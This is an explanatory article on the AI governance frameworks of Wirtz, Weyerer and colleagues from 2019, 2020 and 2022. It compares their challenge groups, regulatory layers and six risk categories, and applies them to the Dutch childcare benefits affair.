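# The "Dark Sides of Artificial Intelligence" Governance Framework of Wirtz, Weyerer and Sturm

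## Where the framework came from and what problem it addresses

The "Dark Sides of Artificial Intelligence" framework is a scheme to help governments decide how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Bernd W. Wirtz, Jan C. Weyerer and Benjamin J. Sturm proposed it in *The Dark Sides of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in the *International Journal of Public Administration* (volume 43, issue 9, pages 818–829). Wirtz, the lead author, works at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. The framework sorts the problems AI raises into three groups (society, law and regulation, and ethics) and places them within a process a government can use to make rules.

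Wirtz, Weyerer and Ines Kehl introduced six categories of AI risk in *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2022), an article in *Government Information Quarterly*. Writers often mistakenly credit these categories to the 2020 article. The two schemes share two authors and much of their vocabulary, but they sort different things into different groups.

### The gap the authors saw

Wirtz and colleagues argue that governments lag behind the development of AI and lack the concepts to keep pace with it. They also found that existing research offered few answers about how a public administration should respond to AI's challenges and use regulation to prevent harm. To fill this gap, they analysed those challenges and earlier approaches to regulating AI, and drew on regulation theory, which studies why and how states intervene in private conduct. Their framework compiles the main aspects of AI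 governance and guides the regulatory process. The article closes with recommendations for public officers.

The claim of a gap in the literature, which academic articles nearly always make, holds up fairly well here. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for classifications of AI risk for *The AI Risk Repository* and have added to the collection since. The 2026 edition has 74 documents, all but five of them from after 2020. The search covered general classifications in English and left out works on a single sector, so it is an imperfect measure of what a public official could have found on regulation. Still, it suggests that there was little to choose from in 2020.

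Gasser and Almeida had already proposed a three-layer governance model in 2017. Burnett-Davis (2025), in *Sustainable and responsible AI adoption*, describes it as a response to unequal information among AI developers, consumers and policymakers. That study, a doctoral research paper on local government, reviews 26 peer-reviewed articles from 2020 to 2024 and finds a gap between conceptual governance frameworks and the actual use of AI in public bodies. Its findings show that the field now lacks tests of governance frameworks rather than the frameworks themselves.

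### The main terms

Wirtz and Weyerer had defined AI a year before the Dark Sides article, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector* (2019), written with Carolin Geyer. That paper aimed to give research on government a common definition. Université Laval's French summary of it, *Les applications et les défis de l'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur public*, gives the definition as the capacity of a computer system to show intelligent behaviour similar to a human's, through the core competencies of perception, understanding, action and learning. An AI application is that technology built into some field of computing, where it interacts with people and data.

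This definition is based on ability and leaves open how engineers build the system, so it has aged better than one tied to a single technique would have. But it doesn't specify how much "understanding" or "learning" a program must display to count as AI. That vagueness is acceptable in a research survey but not in a law, where the threshold determines who has to comply.

*AI governance* means the rules, institutions and procedures by which people steer the development and use of AI. *Regulation* is narrower and covers only the rules that a public authority makes binding. Burnett-Davis contrasts binding or "hard" law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, with "soft law": standards, certifications, codes of conduct, principles and guidelines, which governing bodies have used to inform people before binding rules exist. The practical concern of the 2020 article is regulation, although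 its title uses the word "governance".

In their 2020 article, Wirtz, Weyerer and Sturm use the word *challenge* for a problem that AI raises and that government may have to address. The term is looser than *risk*. Slattery and colleagues, following the Society for Risk Analysis, define an AI risk as a possible "unfortunate occurrence" connected with building AI or putting it to use. A shortage of trained staff is a challenge for a ministry, but it is not itself such an occurrence, though it may lead to one. The distinction matters when merging lists. Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 of the 1,725 entries they had extracted from other people's classifications because the entries did not fit their definition of a risk. One of these read "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was supposed to be the danger.

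A *risk taxonomy* classifies risks by a stated principle, such as their cause or the area of life they harm. By the criteria that Slattery and colleagues apply, a good taxonomy has categories that do not overlap, that together cover the whole field, and that are no more numerous than necessary. Its creators also say how they will revise it, and they try to explain the risks as well as describe them. Most existing taxonomies fail to meet at least one of these criteria. The same label can also refer to quite different harms. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a citizen's freedom from government surveillance, and Slattery and colleagues cite the 2020 article as one of the works that use the word in different senses.

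### What kind of article this is

The 2019 and 2020 papers are both conceptual framework articles, a genre that readers from the natural sciences may find unfamiliar. Researchers writing this kind of article gather ideas and findings from earlier publications, sort them into groups, argue for connections between the groups and often draw the result as a diagram. They run no experiments and collect no data of their own.

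A reader can still check whether such an article draws on sensibly chosen sources, whether its groups really differ from one another, and whether an argument supports each connection. But nobody can confirm the framework as they would a measurement, because the same literature will support more than one sensible arrangement. For example, Wirtz and Weyerer, working with different co-authors, arrived at four groups in 2019, three in 2020 and six in 2022. They changed the groups to suit the somewhat different questions they were asking each time, not because a discovery forced them to.

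### The four-challenge model of 2019

In 2019, Wirtz, Weyerer and Geyer studied government as a user of AI. They observed that earlier researchers had treated the applications and challenges of AI in the public sector separately and in fragments, and they wanted to cover both in one overview. They searched academic search engines and then followed up the references in what they found (snowballing). According to Université Laval, this produced 30 articles. They used 16 publications to identify applications and 17 to identify challenges, so at least three served both purposes if all of them came from the 30.

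From the first set they derived ten kinds of application:

- knowledge management software
- process automation
- virtual agents
- predictive analytics and data visualisation
- identity analytics
- cognitive robotics and autonomous systems
- recommendation systems
- intelligent digital assistants
- speech analytics
- security analytics and threat intelligence

From the second set came the four groups of challenges that make up the model.

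| Group | Challenges in it |
|---|---|
| Technology implementation | System safety; quality and integration of systems and data; financial feasibility; specialisation and expertise |
| Law and regulation | Governance of autonomous intelligent systems; responsibility and accountability; protection of private data |
| Ethics | Compatibility of machine and human value judgements; moral dilemmas; bias and discrimination; the application of rules by AI systems |
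| Society | Replacement and transformation of the workforce; social acceptance and citizens' trust; changes in interaction between people and machines and between machines |

Suppose a benefits office wants software that flags suspicious claims. Its first concerns fall under technology implementation: whether the old case files are good enough to learn from, whether the software will work with the existing database, whether the office can afford it and whether anyone on staff understands it. If a false flag then causes a claimant to lose a payment, the office has to determine who is responsible, which falls under law and regulation. If false flags fall mostly on one ethnic minority, that is an ethics problem. Caseworkers' fears for their jobs and citizens' loss of trust in the office fall under society.

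The framework works well as a checklist for public managers, which is one of the uses Université Laval sees in the article. It is weaker as a taxonomy because its categories overlap. Discrimination is listed under ethics, though it is also unlawful in many countries, and a leak of personal files, which falls under law as a data protection issue, would be at least as much a problem of public trust. The benefits office could enter the same event in two or three rows of the table.

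The authors argued that AI applications and challenges depend on each other, so managers should consider them together. They advised beginning with small pilot projects that raise no ethical problems, that everyone involved can understand and that promise quick success, then building public acceptance from there. This is sensible for an office buying its first chatbot, but less useful to a government facing AI that private companies have already put into wide use, because the government can no longer choose to begin with small, uncontroversial projects.

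The model's method also limits what it can show. Université Laval notes that a conceptual approach does not allow empirical statements or causal conclusions about applications and challenges. The four groups summarize what 17 publications discussed. They do not show how often a challenge occurs in real offices, which one does the most damage, or whether solving one (such as a lack of expertise) would ease another (such as biased results). They also give managers no basis for treating the order of the groups as an order of priority.

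According to Burnett-Davis, Tangi and colleagues applied the model to public bodies in an in-depth case study in 2023 and confirmed that it was usable in practice. They also found that the weight of each challenge depends on the context, and they added a fifth challenge, organisational and cultural change. *Exploring the challenges for artificial intelligence adoption and implementation* is a study of eight European cases in the publications repository of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It refines the 2019 groups by treating the trustworthiness of AI as one challenge that cuts across social acceptance, regulatory compliance, technical feasibility and organisational habits. Like the benefits office example, both results suggest that the four headings are useful places to look for challenges but are incomplete and overlap.

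### Three articles, three schemes

Anyone who meets a reference to "the Wirtz framework" now has three candidates to choose from. The abstracts of the articles help to separate them. In the abstract of the 2020 article, Wirtz, Weyerer and Sturm write of AI challenges, earlier regulatory approaches and a guide for the regulatory process. They mention no risk categories at all. In the abstract of the 2022 article, Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl state that they identify AI risks and guidelines and "classify them into six categories", which they then list:

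- technological, data and analytical
- informational and communicational
- economic
- social
- ethical
- legal and regulatory

The second abstract is much stronger evidence than the first, because it presents the sixfold classification as a result of the 2022 study. The first only omits the classification, which would prove little by itself because abstracts leave out a great deal. Independent readers divide the work the same way. Burnett-Davis credits the four challenges to the 2019 article and the six categories to the 2022 one, and Slattery and colleagues list the 2020 and 2022 articles as separate works, both from Speyer.

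The confusion is understandable because all three articles are cited as "Wirtz et al.", and the subtitles of the later two are nearly interchangeable ("integrated AI governance framework" and "risk and guideline-based integrative framework"). Burnett-Davis dates the six categories correctly in the text, but the caption to the accompanying diagram combines the 2020 article's subtitle with the 2022 article's date. The 2020 article's fame probably contributes too, since people tend to credit well-known articles for related work. When Slattery and colleagues counted citations in May 2024, it had about four times as many as its successor.

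From here on, "the four-challenge model" means the 2019 scheme, "the 2020 framework" means the three groups of challenges and the regulatory process in the Dark Sides article, and "the 2022 framework" means the six risk categories and their matching guidelines.

The 2020 framework grew out of a gap in the 2019 paper, which Université Laval says treated regulation only superficially, although law and regulation was one of its four groups. The 2020 framework makes regulation its main subject and keeps three of those groups. It drops technology implementation, which covered the budgets, databases and shortages of expertise that concern an office installing AI for itself. It is meant for governments writing rules for everyone else's AI.

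## The 2020 framework: three groups of challenges and a process for regulating them

The 2020 framework sorts the problems that AI raises for government into ten challenges. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Risk Frameworks* (2025), a slide deck on the classifications that Slattery and colleagues collected, has the complete list:

| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Society | Workforce substitution and transformation; social acceptance and trust in AI; transformation of human–machine interaction |
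| Law and regulation | Governance of autonomous intelligence systems; responsibility and accountability; privacy and safety |
| Ethics | AI rulemaking for human behaviour; compatibility of AI and human value judgements; moral dilemmas; AI discrimination |

### The missing fourth group

These ten match the challenges in the 2019 four-challenge model almost one for one, except that the four under "technology implementation" are missing. The slide deck alone does not prove that Wirtz and colleagues removed them, because Slattery and colleagues were collecting risks and might have left the group out because a tight budget is not a risk by their definition.

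A second account makes that unlikely. *How Should Public Administrations Foster the Ethical Development and Use* (2022), a review of AI governance proposals by researchers at the VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland, also describes the challenges as societal, ethical and legal. The researchers weren't looking for risks, so they had no reason to filter out management problems. The article itself almost certainly dropped the group.

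The framework still includes technology, but as the thing that government regulates. "System safety", which belonged to the technology implementation group in 2019, may survive in the law group. That group contained "protection of private data" in 2019 and contains "privacy and safety" in 2020. The 2020 framework omits data quality, which is a loss, since a model trained on bad records will produce bad decisions about people whether a ministry or a company runs it.

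### Society

The names of the challenges are short and leave some room for interpretation. It is reasonable to read them in their plainest sense, and the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the public website of the repository, help to distinguish similar challenges.

*Workforce substitution and transformation* refers to AI taking over work that employees used to do and changing the jobs that remain. For example, a clerk who used to decide applications might now spend the day checking a program's decisions.

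That clerk also deals with a machine all day, so the workforce challenge overlaps with the *transformation of human–machine interaction*. The workforce challenge is about who has a job and what the job consists of, while the interaction challenge is about how people behave towards machines, at work or anywhere else. An example is a citizen who now explains a family crisis to a chatbot instead of a person. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes two risks of such interaction. People may rely on a system too much, or hand over so many decisions that they lose control of their own lives.

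*Social acceptance and trust* concerns whether the public will accept AI. More trust is not always better, because people who rely too much on a system trust it more than it deserves. A ministry that campaigns to raise confidence in a faulty program may gain public acceptance for it but create a problem in how people interact with it.

### Law and regulation

An autonomous system acts without a person approving each step, so *governance of autonomous intelligence systems* concerns deciding in advance what the system may do, under what conditions, and who can stop it. A city does this when it requires its driverless buses to stay under 30 kilometres an hour. *Responsibility and accountability* concerns who must answer for the result. If a bus hits a cyclist despite the limit, the city, the operator and the manufacturer have to work out which of them is responsible.

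Working that out requires evidence, so accountability after an accident depends partly on good governance beforehand to ensure that someone keeps records. The VTT researchers report that Tsamados and colleagues (2021) consider it central both to assign moral responsibility for wrongdoing and to trace its causes within an AI system. Without records of what the bus detected and when, a court may be unable to apply even a clear liability rule.

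*Privacy and safety* is an odd pair, because a safety failure usually means something has malfunctioned, while a system can violate privacy when working exactly as designed, for instance by correctly inferring an illness from someone's purchases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative puts the two in separate domains. The pairing makes more sense if "safety" mainly means the security of personal data, which would fit the 2019 wording, but the term could equally mean protection from physical harm. Officials using the framework should check for both.

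### Ethics

In *AI rulemaking for human behaviour*, machines set rules that people live under, which is the reverse of governing autonomous systems. A program that decides which job seekers must report to an office every week is making such rules, even if ministry officials would not call its output a rule. The VTT researchers make much the same distinction between governance *of* AI and governance *with* AI, in which public bodies use AI to regulate or make decisions.

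*Compatibility of AI and human value judgements* concerns whether a machine weighs things as people would. Researchers disagree about how far engineers can achieve this. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist whose work Wirtz and colleagues built on, proposed in 2018 that people codify their values and quantify the social effects of algorithms. Machines could then help groups negotiate trade-offs, and people could more easily monitor whether a system keeps to the agreed terms. Roger Clarke replied in 2019 that "no means exists to encode into artifacts human values", and none to mediate conflicts among them. The VTT researchers, who quote Clarke, treat the matter as open.

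Clarke's objection is strongest for values that people cannot state precisely. An engineer can specify "do not charge the same fee twice" but will struggle to specify "treat claimants with dignity". Rahwan's proposal also needs a way to decide whose codified values count. A machine that mediates between groups cannot make that decision, because it would need the answer before it could mediate.

A *moral dilemma* is even harder to handle because people have no agreed answer for the machine to match. If a hospital's program ranks a patient with a mild rash above one with chest pains, its judgement is incompatible with people's, and engineers know what to fix. But if two equally urgent patients need the only free bed, better engineering cannot determine who should get it.

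*AI discrimination* means that a system treats some groups worse than others without justification. A system can discriminate because it copies human judgement too well, so discrimination is not simply a special case of incompatible values. For example, a program that learns from the decisions of prejudiced caseworkers discriminates because it closely agrees with them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also lists unequal performance as a separate risk. A speech recognition service may work poorly for people with a certain accent although nobody chose to treat them differently. The 2020 framework puts both problems under one heading, although they call for different remedies.

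The ten challenges differ in kind. Discrimination is a harm, accountability is something a state needs in order to deal with harms, and public trust depends largely on how well the state deals with them. An office that checks its system against all ten has considered sensible issues, but it can't tell how dangerous the system is by counting how many it has checked.

### The five layers

The challenges make up one level of a larger structure. The VTT researchers describe five layers, in this order:

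1. **AI technology and services.** Officials find out what kinds of AI exist and where people use them, so that rules can fit the context.
2. **AI challenges.** They consider the social, ethical and legal effects, which is where the ten challenges belong.
3. **Regulation.** They define which challenges and responsibilities regulation should address.
4. **Public policy.** They put binding and non-binding measures into practice, from legislation to codes of conduct, technical standards, certificates and data management tools.
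5. **Collaboration.** They balance the conflicting interests of the people and organisations involved, and try to build trust and shared values among them.

The VTT researchers describe these layers together with Gasser and Almeida's three-layer model. The five-layer sequence must therefore come from Wirtz and colleagues, but some of the detail may be Gasser and Almeida's.

Face recognition shows why it helps to separate the layers. The same technique can unlock a phone or pick one traveller out of a crowd at a railway station. On the technology layer, officials would note that these are different services, because the phone's owner chose to use the software and the traveller did not. On the challenge layer, the station system raises far more serious questions of privacy, discrimination and trust. On the regulation layer, officials might conclude that existing data protection rules are enough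 for the phone but that the station needs new ones. Legislation could then limit who may scan crowds, and a technical standard could set how accurate a system must be for every ethnic group. The police, the railway company and passengers would all have views on both measures.

Separating challenges from regulation is useful because finding a problem does not show that a new rule is the right response. If station staff fear for their jobs, for example, retraining may help them more than a ban would.

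The order of the layers is less helpful. Collaboration is the last layer, but the regulatory process begins with a discussion among the people affected. A ministry that worked through the five layers in order would invite passengers to comment only after choosing its policy. The layers are more useful as a checklist than as a sequence of stages.

### Regulation theory and the regulatory process

Wirtz and colleagues drew on regulation theory, which covers several schools. According to public interest theories, states regulate to prevent harm that private actors would otherwise cause. According to private interest theories, which the economist George Stigler made prominent in 1971, industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests.

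The reasoning of the 2020 framework fits the public interest school. AI technology and services can have harmful effects, so the state regulates them through a process that the VTT researchers summarise in four activities. The first is *participatory framing*, in which the regulator and stakeholders agree on what the problem is. In the station example, the police may see the problem as finding wanted persons, while passengers may see it as constant surveillance. The framing they choose largely determines what will later count as a benefit or a drawback.

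Officials then assess the costs, benefits and risks for each group of stakeholders separately, so that a large gain for the police doesn't hide a loss to passengers whom the system repeatedly misidentifies. They also evaluate the *dynamic impact* of regulation, which is how its effects will develop over time. For example, a strict rule for stations might push crowd scanning into shopping centres or discourage companies from improving their software. Finally, they take regulatory action to manage the risk.

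Evaluating impact over time is probably the hardest part. The VTT researchers discuss the Collingridge dilemma, a long-standing problem in technology policy in which regulators have to choose how to control a technology before they know enough about its effects, which can't be predicted until the technology is widely used. Officials who follow the 2020 framework have to confront this dilemma, but the framework does not resolve it. Two ministries could follow the same process and reach opposite decisions, with a cautious one arguing that the impact is too uncertain to permit the system and a permissive one arguing that it is too uncertain to justify a ban.

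The private interest school suggests another difficulty, which is that companies selling face recognition know far more about it than passengers do and can afford to send experts to every meeting. A participatory process may therefore frame the problem as the companies see it. Buhmann and Fieseler (2021), whose work the VTT researchers review, propose four conditions for a fairer debate on AI: anyone can join, participants learn as much as possible about the topic, all arguments are heard, and what people say can change the decision. A ministry could adopt these as working rules for the framing stage.

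### Who acts, and what public officers should do

Wirtz and colleagues wrote for government and public administration, so the regulator leads the process and stakeholders take part in framing it. It is much less clear which part of government should do what. A parliament, a ministry, a data protection authority and a court could each claim to be the regulator in the station example.

De Almeida and colleagues (2021) went further on this point. Their framework, as the VTT researchers describe it, assigns tasks to legislative, executive and judicial authorities and proposes a regulatory agency that would assess how organisations manage data and risk, audit them and issue certificates. The VTT researchers do not list the 2020 article among the works that call for statutory oversight of AI developers by an independent regulator. An official who wants to know which body should do what will find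 the 2021 framework more useful, although the VTT researchers criticise it as rather top-down, with little room for citizens.

The advice that the VTT researchers credit to the 2020 article is mostly about how to prepare a decision. Governments should base policy on stakeholders' views and on an understanding of what AI can do for society. They should help people understand AI better, build consensus, and weigh costs and benefits where values and interests conflict. This is sound advice, but it gives officials little help when consensus fails and they have to decide against someone's interests.

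In 2022 the VTT researchers observed that nobody had yet empirically tested this framework or others like it, or systematically developed them with stakeholders. The lack of systematic stakeholder involvement is slightly awkward, because participation matters so much in this framework.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards childcare costs. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help check their claims. The model learned from earlier applications and scored new ones by how likely they were to be incorrect. One of the indicators it used was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why the model had given them high scores.

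The authority also reclaimed a full year's allowance or more over small mistakes and treated many parents as fraudsters. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some were left with debts they could not pay. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents, and the government resigned in January 2021. The model was only one cause of the affair, since officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and their customers without using it.

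Wirtz and colleagues did not apply their framework to this case themselves, and applying it now has the benefit of hindsight. The framework appeared only in 2020, so the fair test is what officials would have noticed with something like it when they were designing the model.

They would have noticed discrimination first, because nationality was on the list of indicators before the model had scored any families. They could have spotted the accountability problem just as early by following one application through the office. A reviewer who does not know why a file was sent for review cannot explain the decision to the parent or tell whether the model has made a mistake. The reviewer may also assume that there must be a good reason for a high score, which is the problem of overreliance.

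Considering the compatibility of value judgements would have raised the problem that the model estimated only whether an application was incorrect. Its single score did not distinguish a criminal from a tired parent who misread a form, though a person would normally treat the two very differently. Monitoring public trust would have given no early warning, because trust collapsed after the harm had become known.

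The demand for full repayment, which did much of the damage, fits none of the ten challenges. It came from benefits law and the way officials and courts applied it, and it would have been just as harsh if clerks had chosen the files at random. An official who worked only through the list could have removed nationality from the model, explained every score and still ruined families. But the regulatory process would have led officials to the repayment rule if they had assessed the costs for parents as a separate group, because they would have had to ask what happens to a family after the model flags it.

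The framework describes a government regulating AI, but here the government was the one using it. The tax authority would have carried out that assessment itself. It would have framed the problem, estimated the costs and judged its own model, and it had every reason to see the matter as one of fraud. The data protection authority could be stricter partly because it had no fraud targets to meet.

Officials could have assessed the model honestly and still been unable to decide whether to use it, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 100,000 parents apply, that 2,000 applications contain serious errors, and that officials have time to check 1,000. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 errors and trouble 980 innocent parents. If they check the 1,000 applications with the highest scores instead, they might find 200 errors and trouble 800 innocent parents. The model is better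 on both counts. Now suppose that 10,000 of the applicants are not Dutch citizens and that half of the 800 needless checks fall on them. About 4% of non-citizens are then checked needlessly, compared with less than 0.5% of citizens.

The totals support using the model, but the discrimination challenge counts against it. The framework has officials consider both but contains no rule about which should prevail, or how large a disparity is too large. The law was more definite, and the data protection authority found that the tax authority did not need nationality for this purpose, so the number of errors the indicator helped to catch could not justify its use. Even without the indicator, a model can reproduce much of the same pattern from income or address, and officials would then have had to decide how much of that to accept.

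## The 2022 framework: six categories of risk and matching guidelines

The 2020 framework lists problems and sets out a procedure for deciding on rules, but officials who use it have to find most of the remedies themselves. In the 2022 framework, Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl sorted guidelines, which are measures or principles meant to reduce a risk, into the same six categories as the risks.

### The six categories

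For each category, the table below lists two example risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository's slide deck and one guideline based on Burnett-Davis's account of the article.

| Category | Example risks | Example guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Technological, data and analytical | Biased training data; violation of privacy | Keep control of AI systems while installing and running them |
| Informational and communicational | Manipulation; censorship | Detect and curb disinformation and computational propaganda |
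| Economic | Misuse of market power; disruption of the labour market | Make all AI processes transparent |
| Social | Discrimination; unemployment | Help people who lose their jobs to AI back into work |
| Ethical | Machines that lack human qualities such as fairness; difficulty of defining human values | Adopt an ethical code of conduct |
| Legal and regulatory | Undefined liability; wrong regulation | Set up a supervisory authority |

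The *technological* category mostly covers faults in a system or in its data. PromptRiskDB's *Technological, Data and Analytical AI Risks*, an entry in an online catalogue, reproduces the authors' description. The first risk listed is loss of control, meaning that a system makes decisions people cannot influence. Programming errors come next, and the authors attribute them to a lack of expert knowledge and to systems too complex or opaque to follow. The last risk is scarce, poor or biased data.

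Suppose a city uses a program to rank applicants for public housing. If the program rejects a family and no official can overrule it, the city has lost control. If the code treats a blank income field as zero, that is a programming error. If the program was trained on decades of decisions in which officials favoured married couples, its data are biased. Violation of privacy fits the category less well, because a program that works as intended can still expose an applicant's medical history.

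The *informational and communicational* category concerns what people can learn and say. Its guideline targets computational propaganda, the use of automated accounts and algorithms to spread political messages. The two example risks are manipulation and censorship, and reducing the first can increase the second. For example, a ministry that uses software to remove false posts will also remove some true ones. An official who reads only the guideline, and not both risks, could easily miss this tradeoff.

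Burnett-Davis assigned the themes of the 26 articles in her review to the six categories and found only one mention of manipulation of information and threats to democracy, with no guideline for preventing them. This reflects the state of public administration research more than the size of the danger, since the review covered only articles on AI in the public sector.

In the *economic* category, a company could misuse its market power by raising the price of the only suitable housing software once the city depends on it. Disruption of the labour market, also in this category, covers changes in the supply of jobs and the demand for workers. The *social* category contains unemployment and discrimination. Under its guidelines, government helps reduce harm to people's privacy, safety and finances. The guidelines include help with finding new work, citizen participation and campaigns to raise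 awareness of data security.

One *ethical* risk arises because a machine may lack the sense of fairness that any caseworker has, and the other because people may be unable to agree on what fairness requires. A code of conduct helps more with the first, for instance by requiring a caseworker to look at every rejection. But a code that only tells programmers to build a "fair" system leaves them to settle the disagreement.

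The *legal and regulatory* category includes *undefined liability*, which means that nobody knows in advance who must pay for damage. It also includes *wrong regulation*, which is unusual because the harm could come from the regulator. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a similar heading, "governance failure", for rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI. The plain meaning of "wrong" is broader and would include a rule that is too strict or aimed at the wrong thing.

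Burnett-Davis reports three legal guidelines: filling the gaps in the law, creating a supervisory authority and setting general principles for AI regulation. She also reports a suggestion that governments draw on the expertise of large technology companies to cope with the risks. These companies would advise on rules that bind them, so a government that does this needs its own experts who can tell when the advice is self-serving.

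### The four layers

Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl arrange this material in four layers. Their abstract describes four parts, which presumably correspond to the layers:

1. the AI risks
2. the AI guidelines
3. a *risk management and guidance process*, which connects the risks to the guidelines
4. an *AI governance layer*, which sets out how to implement guidelines that officials have adapted to their own situation

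In risk management, an organisation usually identifies a risk, estimates how likely and serious it is, chooses a response and later checks whether the response worked. In the housing example, officials might notice that single mothers rank unusually low. They would trace this to the old records, estimate how many families have lost a flat because of it, and look up the guidelines for technological risks, where they would find that people should keep control of the system.

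That is still too vague to act on, so in the last layer someone has to decide who will keep control of what, and when. The city might require a named official to review every rejection of a household with children within five days, and to report after six months how often the review changed the result. If the official never changes a result, the city would have to find out whether the program has improved or the review has become a formality.

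Burnett-Davis reviewed several more concrete versions of the technological guideline. Dor and Coglianese (2021) suggest that governments use purchase contracts to make vendors disclose adequate information about their algorithms. Other researchers recommend tools for monitoring and auditing. Kshetri (2024) describes Japanese guidelines that call on organisations adopting AI to disclose their algorithms and training data. Contracts are probably the most practical option for a city, which cannot pass a national law but can refuse to buy a system. However, they only help if officials include disclosure terms before signing.

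The framework matches guidelines to risks by category, but a guideline may not fit every risk in its category. Transparency, the economic guideline, may help a competition authority notice that a company is abusing its position. But transparency about how a robot works does little for a warehouse worker who has lost a job to it. Retraining would help the worker, and that belongs to the social category.

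### Where the categories overlap

The worker's case shows one of two prominent overlaps between the categories. Disruption of the labour market is an economic risk, but it leads to unemployment, which is a social risk. The other overlap is between technological and social risks, because biased training data cause discrimination.

Both divisions are defensible. Biased data are a cause and discrimination is a harm, and a city can have biased data without discrimination if it notices the bias before using the program. A labour market can also change without anyone becoming unemployed, for example if wages fall. An economic risk would then be an effect on markets, and a social risk would be an effect on people.

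The six categories are not consistently sorted by cause or by effect on people. The technological category includes violation of privacy, which is a harm and not a cause. Manipulation has its own category, although sorting by effect on people would place it under social risks. The headings name areas of life and fields of expertise, and one event can easily fall under several of them.

Careful readers have sorted the same risks differently. The MIT slide deck puts privacy under technological risks and discrimination under social ones. Burnett-Davis, who used the six categories to code her articles, put privacy under social risks and discrimination under ethical ones. She also coded "autonomous algorithm" as a legal risk, although she describes the technological guidelines as mainly a response to autonomous decisions. Someone who relied on her codes would find the risk in one category and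 its remedy in another, and would lose the connection the framework is supposed to provide. She sorted the keywords alone and acknowledges that her insights may be subjective, so a team with written rules for doubtful cases might have been more consistent.

Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl probably did not intend the categories to be exclusive. In their abstract, they do not claim that each risk belongs in only one category, and they present the framework as a "comprehensive reference point" for public sector governance. Slattery and colleagues found that many creators of AI risk taxonomies likewise put comprehensiveness ahead of exclusive categories, while others kept their lists short and left risks out.

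The overlap causes the most trouble when people count complaints by category. Suppose a ministry receives 50 complaints about AI. Twenty are about discrimination caused by biased data, ten about other technical faults, ten about other social harms and ten about something else. The table shows three ways to sort them.

| Method | Technological | Social | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cause | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
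| By harm | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Under every category that applies | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

A minister would hire engineers if shown only the first row and equality officers if shown only the second. The third method would make the ministry seem to have 70 problems instead of 50. Comparing ministries, or different years in the same ministry, is valid only if everyone has sorted the complaints the same way.

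Overlap also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If the IT department handles technological risks and the equality office handles social ones, each may assume the other is dealing with the biased housing program. Both may also act without talking to each other, so that one corrects the data while the other writes a manual for the uncorrected version.

PromptRiskDB reproduces a record from MIT's database that labels the technological category "Excluded" and "Not coded". Slattery and colleagues placed 87% of all their entries by type of harm, so failing to place one was fairly unusual. The record gives no reason, but they left out some entries as too broad to code, and this one combines loss of control, programming errors and bad data. It may be too broad for a database even though it works as a heading in an article.

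Slattery and colleagues deal with overlap by classifying each risk twice. The first taxonomy classifies the cause by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after the system went into use. The second classifies the kind of harm. The housing program's bias would count as unintentional and arising before use in the first, and as discrimination in the second, so nobody would have to choose between cause and harm. Some cases remain doubtful, and they labeled 21% of the risks they coded "other", which covers ambiguous causes and those that lie in the interaction between people and machines.

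Overlap does little harm if an official only wants to avoid missing something, because finding discrimination under two headings wastes a few minutes, while overlooking it could harm thousands of people. Overlap can even be useful, because a problem that appears in several categories often needs several remedies. The city should correct its data, compensate the families it turned away and settle who will pay next time. If officials had to file the problem in a single category, they might only correct the data.

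A ministry can keep this advantage and avoid most of the drawbacks by letting staff assign every category that applies to an incident, counting each incident once, and making one named person responsible for it.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair falls under at least three categories. The unexplained scores were a technological risk, and the use of nationality led to discrimination, which is a social risk. The scores also could not distinguish careless parents from fraudsters, as a human sense of fairness would require, and this is an ethical risk. The parents' debts match neither economic example, but the social guideline on financial harm would cover them. The rule on full repayment comes closest to "wrong regulation", though only if that heading includes benefits law as well as rules about AI. Nothing in the affair clearly belongs under manipulation or censorship.

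### What changed from the 2020 framework

Several of the 2020 framework's ten challenges have a recognisable successor among the 2022 risks, though often in a different group:

| 2020 challenge | 2020 group | Closest place in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce substitution and transformation | Society | Split between economic and social |
| Governance of autonomous intelligence systems | Law and regulation | Technological, as loss of control |
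| Responsibility and accountability | Law and regulation | Legal and regulatory, as undefined liability |
| Privacy and safety | Law and regulation | Privacy is now technological |
| AI discrimination | Ethics | Social, with biased data under technological |
| Compatibility of AI and human value judgements | Ethics | Ethical, as the difficulty of defining human values |

The informational and communicational category is the main addition. None of the ten challenges covered propaganda or censorship, although a government might want to regulate both. Misuse of market power is also new, and it gives officials a reason to ask who owns a system as well as how it behaves.

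The technological category brings back data quality and expertise from the technology group of the 2019 model. A shortage of experts, which was an obstacle to installing AI in the 2019 model, is in the 2022 framework a cause of programming errors and therefore of harm to people outside the office.

Two of the three social challenges from 2020, public trust and the changing relationship between people and machines, do not appear among the example risks of 2022. Burnett-Davis codes employees' resistance to AI as a social risk, which preserves a small part of the public trust challenge. An official worried that citizens rely too much on a chatbot will find that concern reflected more clearly in the 2020 list.

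The new framework also replaces the term "challenge" with "risk", but its contents have changed less than the new term suggests. Discrimination and censorship are risks in the sense that Slattery and colleagues use, but the difficulty of defining human values is not, because it is a lasting problem rather than a possible event.

Regulation was the main subject for Wirtz and colleagues in 2020, but in the 2022 framework, legal and regulatory guidelines are one group among six, alongside measures such as codes of conduct and retraining. This makes the newer framework more useful to a city or agency that has to manage its own AI and has little power to make law. A parliament drafting a statute may prefer the 2020 framework, which sets out a process for deciding whether and how to regulate.

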